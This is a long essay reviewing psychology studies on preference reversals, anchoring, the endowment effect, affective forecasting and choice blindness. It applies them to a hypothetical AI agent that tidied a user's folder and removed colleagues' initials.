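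In an experiment with 98 students and two televisions, Hsee produced a preference reversal by explaining one attribute and leaving the other unexplained. At first the students saw unexplained ratings for picture clarity and warranty, and they valued the television with the clearer picture more highly whether they judged the two together or separately. Then Hsee told them the warranty figure was a number of months. Students who saw both televisions still preferred the one with the clearer picture, but those who saw only one now tended to offer more if it had the longer warranty.

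The finished folder may have done something similar for the user. When she wrote her request, she could hardly have weighed how visible her colleagues' work should be, because her folders had always shown it and she had nothing to compare them with. The bare folder gave her a comparison, and she could see at once that she disliked the difference. The benefits of merging are harder to judge, because she doesn't know how long a client would take to find the right budget among four versions, or whether ten seconds would matter. So credit may decide her verdict, even if she would give readability more weight once she could judge both.

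A colleague who had never seen the old folder would probably not notice that the initials were missing, and would judge the folder mainly by how tidy it looked. This case goes further than Hsee's experiments, because his participants read about every attribute before answering, while the user had not thought of the initials.

An agent could use the remedy from the CD player experiment and make both sides of the trade-off easier to judge beforehand. It could tell her that most file names currently show an author and none would after the merge, and that a client would open one budget instead of looking through four. She could then compare the options on readability as well as credit.

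However, people may not judge better when they see both options. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments do not settle whether people judge reliably in either situation. The user might care about a difference when she sees the two folders side by side but never notice it in a month of normal work. Judging options separately can also lead to odd results. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Users might likewise think less of the result if an agent added a useful index with one broken link than if it added nothing.

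### How a first answer sets later ones

People may also find it hard to say how much they want something, even when they know which of two things they want more. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students each turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw decided which answer counted, so students could end up buying something.

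The students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. They were unsure what the products were worth to them, but they agreed on how to rank familiar products that clearly differed in quality.

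Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices and settle on a figure only when they have to. Someone might think an ordinary bottle of wine is worth anything from $5 to $30. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for it, she will then name a higher price for a better bottle. Her answers fit together because she keeps the later ones consistent with the first, which could easily have been different.

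The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products. To remove that uncertainty, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listen to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then said nine times how much they would need to be paid to listen for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, but the gap between them did not shrink over the nine rounds, even though they knew what the sound was like.

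Auctions did not remove the effect either. When 53 students bid against one another in small groups, bids converged within each group, but groups that had started with a high figure stayed well above those that had started with a low one. This makes the evidence from markets for bets harder to interpret, because people may grow more consistent with practice either by discovering what they want, as Plott proposed in his discovered preference hypothesis, or by settling around whatever figure they and the people near them first used.

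In an experiment with 90 students, those with higher social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear annoying sounds, and those with lower numbers demanded $3.55. But when the students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their numbers had no detectable effect on where they placed it. The prices they put on their dislike seem to have been arbitrary, but the study gives little reason to think the dislike itself was.

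Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated part of this work and found a weaker effect. They also warn that a striking first result is more likely to be false when studies are small or many researchers are exploring the same question. Before their paper appeared in print, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in a post on their blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new results were consistent with the original ones and that Maniadis and colleagues had misread them as a failure to replicate. A weaker effect in a second sample can be consistent with a strong one in the first if both estimates are uncertain. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than it appears from the keyboard prices.

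If the user's objection works like a first price, she may complain about missing initials in later folders to stay consistent with her first complaint, and a year of matching complaints might all stem from that one. The agent could learn more by asking her to rank the missing initials against other annoyances, such as a misnamed file or a slow search, than by asking how many minutes of extra work the initials are worth. Her preference for a tidy folder over one missing the only copy of the budget, because the agent deleted it, would involve little construction.

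### Losing something and the order of thoughts

The user had the initials before she lost them, and owning something can itself change how much people value it. The economist Richard Thaler called this the *endowment effect*. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* describes markets in which some participants received coffee mugs that they could sell to others. Few mugs sold, because the owners wanted more for them than most other people would pay. The owners had only had the mugs briefly, so a long attachment could not explain their prices.

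In a related design, which the economist Jack Knetsch used in 1989, experimenters give each person one of two items at random and offer to swap it for the other. Whatever people's tastes, about half should get the item they like less and want to swap, but only around one in ten swaps. This is good evidence that people's attachment comes from having the item.

The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose the user values a tidier folder at 15 points, would value adding visible initials to a bare folder at 10, and counts losses double. When she writes the request, she thinks only of tidiness and expects to gain 15. When she opens the folder, she gains 15 but feels a loss of 20 from the missing initials, so she objects. If she had started with the bare folder and the agent had added the drafts and initials, she would have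 gained 10 but felt a loss of 30 from the reduced tidiness, so she would have objected then too.

With these numbers, her objection depends on which folder she had first, and she has no single ranking of the two for the agent to find. The numbers are invented, and the endowment effect varies in strength. Burson, Faro and Rottenstreich (2013) report in *Multiple unit holdings yield attenuated endowment effects* that it is weaker when people hold several units of the same good. A user with dozens of similar drafts might therefore feel less attached to them than the owner of a single mug feels to the mug. It is also unclear how soon she would start to treat the bare folder as her own, after which restoring the drafts could feel like a loss.

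Some economists dislike the name "endowment effect" because it assumes one explanation of the effect. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed another in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). According to their *query theory*, people value something by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "What is good about having this?" and "What is good about having the money instead?" Answering the first question makes answers to the second harder to recall. Someone selling a mug tends to begin with reasons to keep it, while someone choosing between a mug and cash tends to begin with reasons to take the cash, so they reach different prices even if they could have thought of the same reasons.

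To test this, Johnson and colleagues had people list their thoughts while they decided. They scored the order from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a person listed every thought in favour of the mug before any against it. Sellers scored 0.62 and people without a mug 0.26. These scores alone don't show that the order affects prices, because sellers may have wanted to keep the mug first and then produced reasons for it. Johnson and colleagues therefore also told people which kind of reason to list first. Reversing the usual order could eliminate the gap in prices, and changing the order could create a similar gap among people who did not own a mug. So the order of people's thoughts can help produce a valuation as well as reflect one they already have.

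The request to tidy the folder would have led the user to think first about clutter and the client. When the agent removed the initials, she had a reason to think first about how they had helped her colleagues, which may have made the benefits of a single clean file harder to bring to mind afterward. Removing something can in this way create an attachment that did not exist before. If the agent had asked her earlier what she wanted from a tidy folder, she would have had no reason to mention the initials.

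Asking her a more specific question beforehand could have produced the same attachment. "Would you miss the initials?" starts with the loss, and "Would one clean file be easier for the client, even without the initials?" starts with the gain, but both mention that the initials would be gone. If she would have said yes to both, her wish to keep the initials was constructed, and the agent could not have uncovered it by choosing the right question.

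Query theory applies most clearly when people rely on memory. It makes no direct prediction when all the relevant information is in front of them, although they may still look first at whatever supports keeping what they have. The user looking at a bare folder has to remember the old drafts. If the agent opened the archive beside it, she could check what she had learned from the initials and how cluttered the old folder had been, and she would depend less on which came to mind first.

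## Forecasting studies: predicting one's own reaction to a result

Suppose the agent had asked the user, "Would you mind if the initials no longer showed?" To answer, she would have had to imagine the finished folder and predict how she would feel about it. Psychologists call this *affective forecasting*. The choice experiments showed that a person's answer can depend on the question's wording. Forecasting studies show that people can also answer a fair question sincerely and still be wrong about how they will feel.

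In a typical study, people predict how they will feel at a set time after an event, such as an election. When that time comes, they report how they feel, and the researchers compare the report with the forecast. Some researchers follow the same people throughout. Others save time by comparing the forecasts of people who have not had an experience with the reports of people who have, which works only if the two groups are otherwise alike.

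According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), an overview of research on the subject, people predict well whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant but are much worse at predicting how strong it will be. Studies usually find that people overestimate how strongly or how long a future event will affect their emotions, a tendency called *impact bias*.

### Setbacks that hurt less than expected

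In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked students at the University of Texas about romantic breakups. The 194 who had never been through one predicted that their general happiness two months after a breakup would be 3.89 on a seven-point scale. But 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42, about the same as the first group's current rating of 5.27. Some of the 36 had presumably ended the relationship themselves and may have been glad it was over.

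Gilbert and colleagues next studied tenure decisions, since few people are glad to be refused a permanent academic post. They asked 33 assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision, and asked former assistant professors at the same college how happy they were now.

| Outcome and time since the decision | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Refused tenure, first 5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 (7 people) |
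| Refused tenure, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 (13 people) |
| Granted tenure, first 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 (25 people) |
| Granted tenure, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 (22 people) |

The assistant professors expected that being granted or refused tenure would affect them more in the first five years than it seemed to affect people who had already had the decision. Their forecasts for later years were about right. However, the largest gap between forecast and experience is based on only seven people. Those who dreaded refusal most may also have worked hardest to avoid it, so the people who were refused may have cared less about tenure to begin with.

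Gilbert and colleagues questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them a month later. Those who had supported the loser, Ann Richards, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07 if she lost, but a month later it was 5.33. On election day they rated the winner, George W. Bush, 2.93 out of 7 and expected to rate him the same if he won, but a month later they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the change.

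Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call the psychological immune system, the many ways people make the best of a bad outcome, such as finding excuses for it or noticing its advantages. *Immune neglect* is the failure to take these into account when making a forecast. In a laboratory test, students received an unflattering assessment of their personality, supposedly from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. According to a later summary in *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), people were less upset when the assessment came from the computer, presumably because they could dismiss it more easily. People who only predicted their reaction, however, expected to be equally upset either way.

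In the three field studies, people overestimated their reactions to bad events much more than to good ones, which also fits this explanation. The average effect was a correlation of about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. But Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that a loss may have seemed a bigger event than the matching gain.

People can also mispredict their reaction because they imagine the wrong event. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly through a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. Similarly, a user who reads that the agent will leave "one clean file for each document" might picture clean files with her colleagues' names still on them. She could then predict her reaction to those files correctly and still object to the real ones.

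### Forgetting the rest of life

Immune neglect cannot explain why people sometimes overestimate how long they will enjoy a success, since they have no reason to defend themselves against good news. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) proposed that people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. They called this *focalism* and tested it on college football fans.

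About two months before a game, 27 fans at the University of Virginia predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win or a loss. Half had first filled in a "diary" for a day soon after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and studying. Virginia won, and fans who had not filled in the diary were 0.14 points below their normal happiness the next day on a nine-point scale, although they had predicted being 1.43 points above it. Those who had filled it in had predicted a rise of only 0.08 points and were 0.54 points below normal. The reminder that they would still have classes and meals led them to predict less excitement.

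With so few fans, the difference in accuracy between the two groups was only marginally significant. But a larger study of 88 fans also found that the diary made forecasts more moderate. On the Monday or Tuesday after several games, Wilson and colleagues then asked other fans what they had been thinking about that day. Three of the 283 thoughts the fans listed were about football.

Asking a user "Would you mind if the initials no longer showed?" focuses her attention much as a question about a single game does. While she answers, she is thinking about the initials and little else. A week later she will be dealing with a client and opening other files, and she may never look for the initials.

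### Whether the bias is partly a measurement error

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual procedure exaggerates the impact bias. Researchers ask someone to imagine that a candidate has won, then ask how happy she will be in general. After the election, they ask how happy she is in general, without mentioning the candidate. Having just imagined his victory, she may take the first question to mean how she will feel *about it*. If so, she is answering a different question each time, and the gap between her forecast and her report is a poor measure of how well she knows herself.

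This is easy to confuse with focalism, in which a person understands that the question is about her general mood but wrongly expects the event to dominate it. Levine and colleagues argue that people misunderstand the question, though they accept that focalism also happens.

Levine and colleagues studied 394 students who had a clear favourite in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. One to three days after the election, the researchers randomly divided each half again and asked some students about their general happiness and others about their feelings towards the result. They also ran a study of exam grades. In both studies, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event. They overestimated only when they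 had predicted their feelings in general and later reported them with no mention of the event. Most people had misread the general question, and a clearer version significantly reduced the overestimation.

People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their general mood. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their emotions in electronic diaries for several days, some months before and some months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The emotions they recorded did not change. But when researchers asked the same people how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. On a far smaller scale, the user could be cheerful all week and still be annoyed every time she opened the folder.

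Gilbert and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. In their view, someone who fails to realise that an event will soon be out of mind has made a real mistake about the future, not one created by the researcher's question. They also designed their laboratory studies so that people reported their feelings only minutes after the bad news, when they could hardly have forgotten it. The results from the personality assessments are therefore harder to dismiss than those from the tenure or election studies.

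Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that the meta-analysis in *Accuracy and Artifact* left out many studies with contrary results, classified and coded others wrongly, and merged conditions that the original researchers had designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern was the same after they made the exclusions and changes their critics wanted. Lench and Levine later reported similar preliminary findings, summarised on the grants website Grantome. People overestimated how often and how long they would have a feeling but predicted its intensity far better, if anything slightly underestimating it. These findings come from one side of the dispute, but Wilson and Gilbert's objections concern intensity, and neither side denies that people can overestimate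 how long a feeling will last.

An agent usually asks about a particular thing, so Levine and colleagues' results are more relevant, and they are fairly encouraging. The user may be able to say how much missing initials would bother her when she notices them. But students know what an election or an exam grade is like, whereas she has probably never seen her folder without initials. The specific question helps only if she pictures what the agent intends to make.

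### Predicting from today's state of mind

Hungry people tend to buy too much food. They know that they will be less hungry after dinner but don't allow for it enough. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call this *projection bias*, because people project their present tastes onto the future. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003) they express it with a formula:

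ũ(c, s′ | s) = (1 − α)·u(c, s′) + α·u(c, s)

Here c is the thing she is valuing, s is her state now and s′ is her state when she will use it. The function u gives its actual worth to her in each state, and ũ is what she predicts it will be worth. The bias is measured by α, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts her future tastes correctly, and at 1 she assumes they will be the same as today.

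Suppose a winter coat would be worth $100 to someone if the weather stayed as cold as it is today, but the coming weeks will be mild, so it will be worth only $40. If α is 0.4, she predicts (0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 100), or $64. The coat costs $55, so she orders it. When it arrives on a mild day, it is worth $40 to her, and she sends it back if returning it costs less than the $15 she would lose by keeping it. She would not have ordered it if she had been shopping on a mild day.

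In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) looked for this pattern in real catalogue purchases of cold-weather goods. They estimated that an order placed on a day that was 30°F colder was 3.95 percent more likely to be returned. As a relative increase, that would raise a 10% return rate to about 10.4%, so the weather can explain only a small part of why people return things, and poor fit presumably explains more. The result is still valuable because the buyers were spending their own money and did not know that anyone would study their forecasts.

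It also resembles the folder case more closely than an election does, since a buyer can reject a coat that matches the catalogue's description. The shop has made no mistake, and her tastes may not have changed. She may always have wanted warm coats in cold weather and light ones in mild weather, but misjudged how much the second preference would matter. Cold days may also attract more impulsive shoppers, who return more of what they buy, so projection bias may not explain the whole effect on returns.

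A busy afternoon could affect the user the way cold weather affects the buyer. If she writes "tidy" an hour before the client arrives, she may expect to still want the simplest possible folder later, but then open it on a quiet Monday, when her colleagues' work matters more to her. On that Monday, she could make the opposite mistake and insist on initials, forgetting how much they will get in her way during the next rush.

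This complicates the test for an implied preference, which was to ask what the user would have said before the result. In the coat example, the buyer would have said on the cold day that she would want the coat in mild weather, even if asked fairly. She would have been wrong, although her tastes were settled. A user's objection can therefore follow from stable preferences even if she never expressed it beforehand. To avoid mistaking such an objection for a constructed preference, a researcher would need to ask her in more than one state, or ask similar people who are already in the state she will be in when she uses the folder.

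### Results that people can still change

The agent archived the original drafts, so the user can restore them whenever she likes. Gilbert and Ebert found that having this kind of option can make people like a result less, though most people would consider it an advantage.

In the study, Harvard students took a short photography course. Each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them, printed two in a darkroom with an instructor's help, and rated on a 17-point scale how much they preferred one print to the other. Then the instructor asked them to give one print up, supposedly for a file of student work in England. She told some students that the print would leave that night and that they could not change their minds. She told the others that she would keep it for a few days and phone before sending it, in case they wanted to swap.

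Some students predicted how they would feel about the two prints four days later. They did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference. The others took their print home and reported by email a few days later how they felt about the two prints. On average, the preference for the print they had kept grew by more than a point among those who could not swap and shrank by more than a point among those who could. Only one student took up the offer to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left that student out of the analysis.

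The gap was still there about a week later, after the option to swap had expired, though by then it was only marginally significant. The students who could swap reported that they had thought about their prints no more than the others had and were about as content with their situation. They seem not to have noticed that the offer was affecting them.

Gilbert and Ebert explain this by immune neglect. Someone who is stuck with a small car comes to see it as snug, while someone who can still return it keeps asking whether it is too small. But students who knew they could not swap might also have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert had 60 students rank nine art posters and choose between the ones they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only after the choice whether they could exchange their poster during the next month. When they ranked the posters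 again 15 minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster had moved it up by about 0.7 of a place on average, while those who could had hardly moved it. Forecasters again expected no difference.

Gilbert and Ebert then described the two versions of the poster study to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. About 66% chose the one that allowed an exchange, the version in which people had ended up liking their poster less.

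The studies were small, with 25 students in the main comparison of photographs and 29 in the comparison of posters, and both results were only moderately strong statistically. The results also may not fully apply to delegation to an agent. The students chose their print or poster themselves, and people may be keener to justify their own choice than an agent's. The students also liked their two options about equally, or at least did not mind them, whereas a user with a serious complaint, such as a missing page, would probably not grow fond of the result just because she could not undo it.

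At most, one can reasonably extrapolate that a user who is nearly indifferent between two versions may be slower to accept the agent's version if she can easily go back. An agent that finishes with "I can restore the old drafts at any time, so tell me if anything bothers you" may even prompt her to look for something that bothers her. Researchers could test this by giving similar users the same finished folder, telling only some of them that the old drafts are archived, and asking all of them a week later how much they like the result. If the users who knew about the archive objected more often, their objections would depend partly on the offer to undo the work.

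The agent still has good reason to keep the originals. Gilbert and Ebert themselves write that the chance to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about an outcome in advance and could make a dreadful mistake, and this is true of much delegated work. If the user turns out to need the deleted drafts, liking the folder slightly more would not make up for losing them.

### The answer beforehand and the complaint afterwards

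The user's answer to "Would you mind if the initials no longer showed?" can be wrong in either direction. She may say yes because the question makes her think only of the initials, or because she doesn't foresee how quickly she would get used to a simpler folder. She may say no because she is in a hurry, or because she imagines something milder than what the agent plans. After a mistaken yes, the agent leaves clutter she would have been happy to lose, and after a mistaken no, it goes ahead with her permission and she objects anyway. Her objection doesn't show that she answered carelessly or has changed her mind about credit. If the agent shows her a preview, she still has to predict her reaction, though with more information.

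The agent can make some of these errors less likely. It could give the file's name as it would appear, "Proposal.docx", so that she doesn't imagine a file with names attached. As in the football study, it could also ask what she will use the folder for over the next week before it asks about the initials, so that she judges them as one feature of a folder she has work to do in. Nobody has tried these questions on users of agents. The diary also only made fans' forecasts of their general happiness more moderate, and it may not make forecasts about a particular annoyance more accurate.

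When the user first opens the folder, what she says about her feelings may be entirely accurate, but it is uncertain how long those feelings will last. The election study suggests that she could easily be wrong if she assumes she will mind as much next month as she does now.

Even if the user's annoyance fades, she may still have had a preference before the result. Richards's supporters stated theirs on election day, before the votes came in. A month later they thought better of Bush, but still rated him well below the 5.00 his own supporters gave him. They had grown used to an outcome they had not wanted. Similarly, the user might come to tolerate a folder without the initials even if she had wanted them all along.

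Because the agent can restore the drafts in seconds, it has little reason to make her wait and see. It has more reason to wait before treating her complaint as a rule for every folder it tidies later. But once it restores the drafts, she is no longer using the folder without them, so neither of them will find out whether she would have stopped minding.

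## Swapped-choice and repeat-rating studies: how well people track their own preferences

In the forecasting studies, people had to predict a reaction they had not yet had. Keeping track of a choice they made a minute ago should be easier. Suppose the agent shows the user two mock-ups of the folder, and she picks the one with the initials. If it then shows her the one without them, labels it as her choice and asks why she prefers it, she should object.

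Psychologists have run swapped-choice studies with photographs, moral opinions and AI answers. Because they know what each person chose before the swap, they don't have to rely on people's memories of what they wanted. Other researchers ask people to judge the same thing twice, sometimes days apart, and check whether the two judgments match.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive. According to a summary in the medical journal NEJM, each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs, for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. After six of the choices, the experimenter immediately showed them the chosen photograph again and had them explain why they had picked it, but in three of those cases used a card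 trick to swap in the face they had rejected.

In one experiment, people chose between faces, and researchers sometimes swapped the chosen face for the other one. People pointed out only 13% of the swaps on the spot and had still not noticed 70% by the end of the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014). Some praised a feature found only in the face they were given. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*, which means failing to report that one's choice was secretly swapped, often while giving reasons for the option not chosen.

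People's reasons for swapped faces were about as emotional, detailed and confident as their reasons for faces they had actually chosen. So a good explanation is poor evidence that the person had that reason when she chose. The user might explain fluently that the initials protect a junior colleague's reputation, but she could have thought of this years ago or while speaking.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, by researchers from the same group, extended the work from faces to moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey on moral principles and on dilemmas then in the news. The researchers used a magic trick to reverse two of each participant's answers, then asked participants to discuss what they had apparently written. Participants did not comment on most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued clearly for the opposite of the view they had stated moments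 before. Choice blindness can therefore affect moral opinions as well as judgments of faces.

### Swapping the AI answer a person preferred

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people making these choices would notice if the answer they chose was swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer.

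Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

It would be easy to conclude that people defended the wrong answer 91% of the time, but Wu's analysis of their reasons does not support this:

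| What the justification referred to | Number of the 200 swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the swapped answer. Over a third described the merits of an answer that was no longer on the page. Their writers may have remembered their choice without reading the page, or may have noticed the mistake and given their real reason anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation. Language models sorted the justifications, with a manual check, so the shares are less certain than the count of explicit reports.

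The participants may also have cared little about these choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing verdicts only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The result therefore probably applies best to a user who clicks through details that hardly matter to her.

In further tests, Wu found that some AI judges accepted a false account of their own earlier choice. Wu also found that reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when a tenth of their training labels were wrong.

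### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

In all these studies, the researchers counted a swap as missed if the participant did not mention it, but people may notice something and keep quiet. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people notice something without reporting it.

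In the first experiment, 41 people each chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs 30 times. In eight of these trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, they learned about the swaps and marked the affected pairs on a sheet. In the second experiment, 23 people did much the same with black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

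| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Swaps identified afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

In both experiments, pupils widened more after a swap than after a trial without one, including when people did not report the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect a swap without reporting it, which they call *covert detection*. They estimate that this happened in 135 of the 206 unreported swaps, or 65.5%.

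Pupil size alone does not show whether people noticed a swap they did not report. An earlier study also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, but the researchers attributed this to mental effort and thought the participants were unaware of the change. In the experiment with colour photographs, pupils did not widen significantly after the few swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, though only 16 such trials were available for analysis.

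The test with the sheet has a weakness too. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who remembers choosing a beach and then talking about a mountain could work out afterwards that a swap had occurred, even if she noticed nothing at the time. The test can also miss swaps that people did notice. In the experiment with faces, participants later identified only about half of the swaps they had reported aloud.

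People's comments before they learned about the swaps are more convincing. When the experimenter asked whether anything had been special about the first experiment, 30 of the 41 mentioned that their selections had changed. One participant had reacted to the wrong picture with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then given reasons for choosing it. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps during the task, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. Many of those who reported only some of the swaps had suspected that they had pressed the wrong key.

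Part of the gap between Wu's 9% and these results comes from how the researchers counted. Grassi and colleagues also counted a swap as reported if the person clearly referred to the original picture. If Wu had counted every justification that matched the original answer, the rate would have been 43.5%. That is an upper limit, since some of those justifications may not have referred to the original answer clearly enough.

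Other studies also found that more people mention a swap when someone asks. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with faces on 32 people in Singapore. Participants reported 16.9% of the swaps immediately, and only 12 people reported any. Another 12 described the swaps when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any problems with the task.

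Sauerland and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to speak up about a swap when the choice affects them. They told some of 87 German high-school students that their headmaster would use their answers to decide what to buy for the school. The students chose between two classroom chairs, and the computer then showed them the one they had rejected. Of the students who believed the choice would affect their school, 11.1% noticed the swap, compared with 9.5% of the others. In both groups, more than half identified the swap in a later questionnaire. Each student saw only one swap, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of caring about the result.

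People probably miss some swaps, especially between similar faces they will never see again. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection conclusive, which seems too strong a claim for swapped faces. Still, they have shown that people can defend an option they know they did not choose.

This matters for the folder because a user can have an objection before she voices it. Suppose she read the plan, saw that the agent would remove the initials, and assumed it had a good reason. She says nothing until she opens the folder. Now suppose instead that she read the same plan and saw no conflict with anything she wanted. In both cases, the agent receives no complaint before she opens the folder, and it would receive none if she were delighted with the plan.

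A user's silence is therefore weak evidence that she agrees with the result. An agent that needs to know could ask "Does anything here differ from what you had in mind?", much as Taya and colleagues asked about problems. This invites her to mention something she noticed but assumed was intended, though it would not help if she had not noticed anything.

People can also confidently reject a result that matches what they wanted beforehand. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) studied this opposite mistake in *The right face at the wrong place*. Participants rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. They were very confident, and the mistake changed their later preferences. Their error concerned their own physical movements, so the study is a distant comparison for delegated work.

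### What a swap does to later preferences and memories

After the swaps, Taya and colleagues had participants rate each face separately. People normally rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected. The table gives the average gap, in standard deviations of each person's ratings, for the 25 people who also rated the faces again about two weeks later:

| What happened after the choice | Gap the same day | Gap two weeks later |
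|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The person explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| The person explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

People who defended a face they had rejected came to like it more relative to the one they had chosen, so that preference was partly constructed. Explaining a real choice also strengthened people's preference for it. Both effects had disappeared two weeks later, although the sample was small. Asking the user to justify her complaint while she is still looking at the bare folder may temporarily strengthen the preference the agent is trying to measure.

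People also seem to keep their original opinions after seeing a false record of them. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked, from 1 to 10. The researchers then showed each participant their ratings again and asked them to explain ten, including three that the researchers had secretly changed by three points. Participants detected 40.5% of the changes.

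After filling in some unrelated questionnaires, the participants learned that some ratings had been altered, though not which ones, and tried to recall their original ratings. They recalled the original exactly for 46.2% of the altered ratings and 45.8% of the unaltered ones. They gave the false rating as their own in only about 3% of the altered cases. How often they recalled the original did not differ significantly between changes they had noticed and changes they had missed.

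The false ratings still had a small influence. The ratings people recalled were on average 0.53 points from their original ratings after an alteration and 0.27 points otherwise, and they shifted in the direction of the alteration. Sagana and colleagues point out that people may have judged the faces again instead of remembering their ratings. Whether they remembered or judged again, most people could still give something close to their first opinion once they knew that the record might be wrong.

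An agent's summary of a user's wishes is a similar kind of record. A user who reads "You wanted one clean file per document" may accept it without comment even though she would describe her wishes differently if asked. The agent could tell her that the summary may contain mistakes and ask her to correct it, but it would be better to ask what she wants before showing her the summary.

### Remembering an opinion after it has changed

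The people in Sagana's study had little reason to change their minds about the faces. People remember their earlier opinions less accurately when those opinions have changed. In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against a position they had previously supported. They then asked some students what they thought now and others what they had thought before writing. According to *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982), people tended to recall their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones, even when they had recently changed them.

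Bem explained this with *self-perception theory*, the idea that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and circumstances, much as an observer would. A student who has just argued for a position concludes that she agrees with it. Whether the theory explains why attitudes change is controversial, but the error in recall does not depend on it. The students in Goethals and Reckman's bussing experiment made the same mistake after a group discussion.

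A user who says "I never wanted that" could be making the same error, so even a sincere memory is weak evidence that she had the preference before she saw the result.

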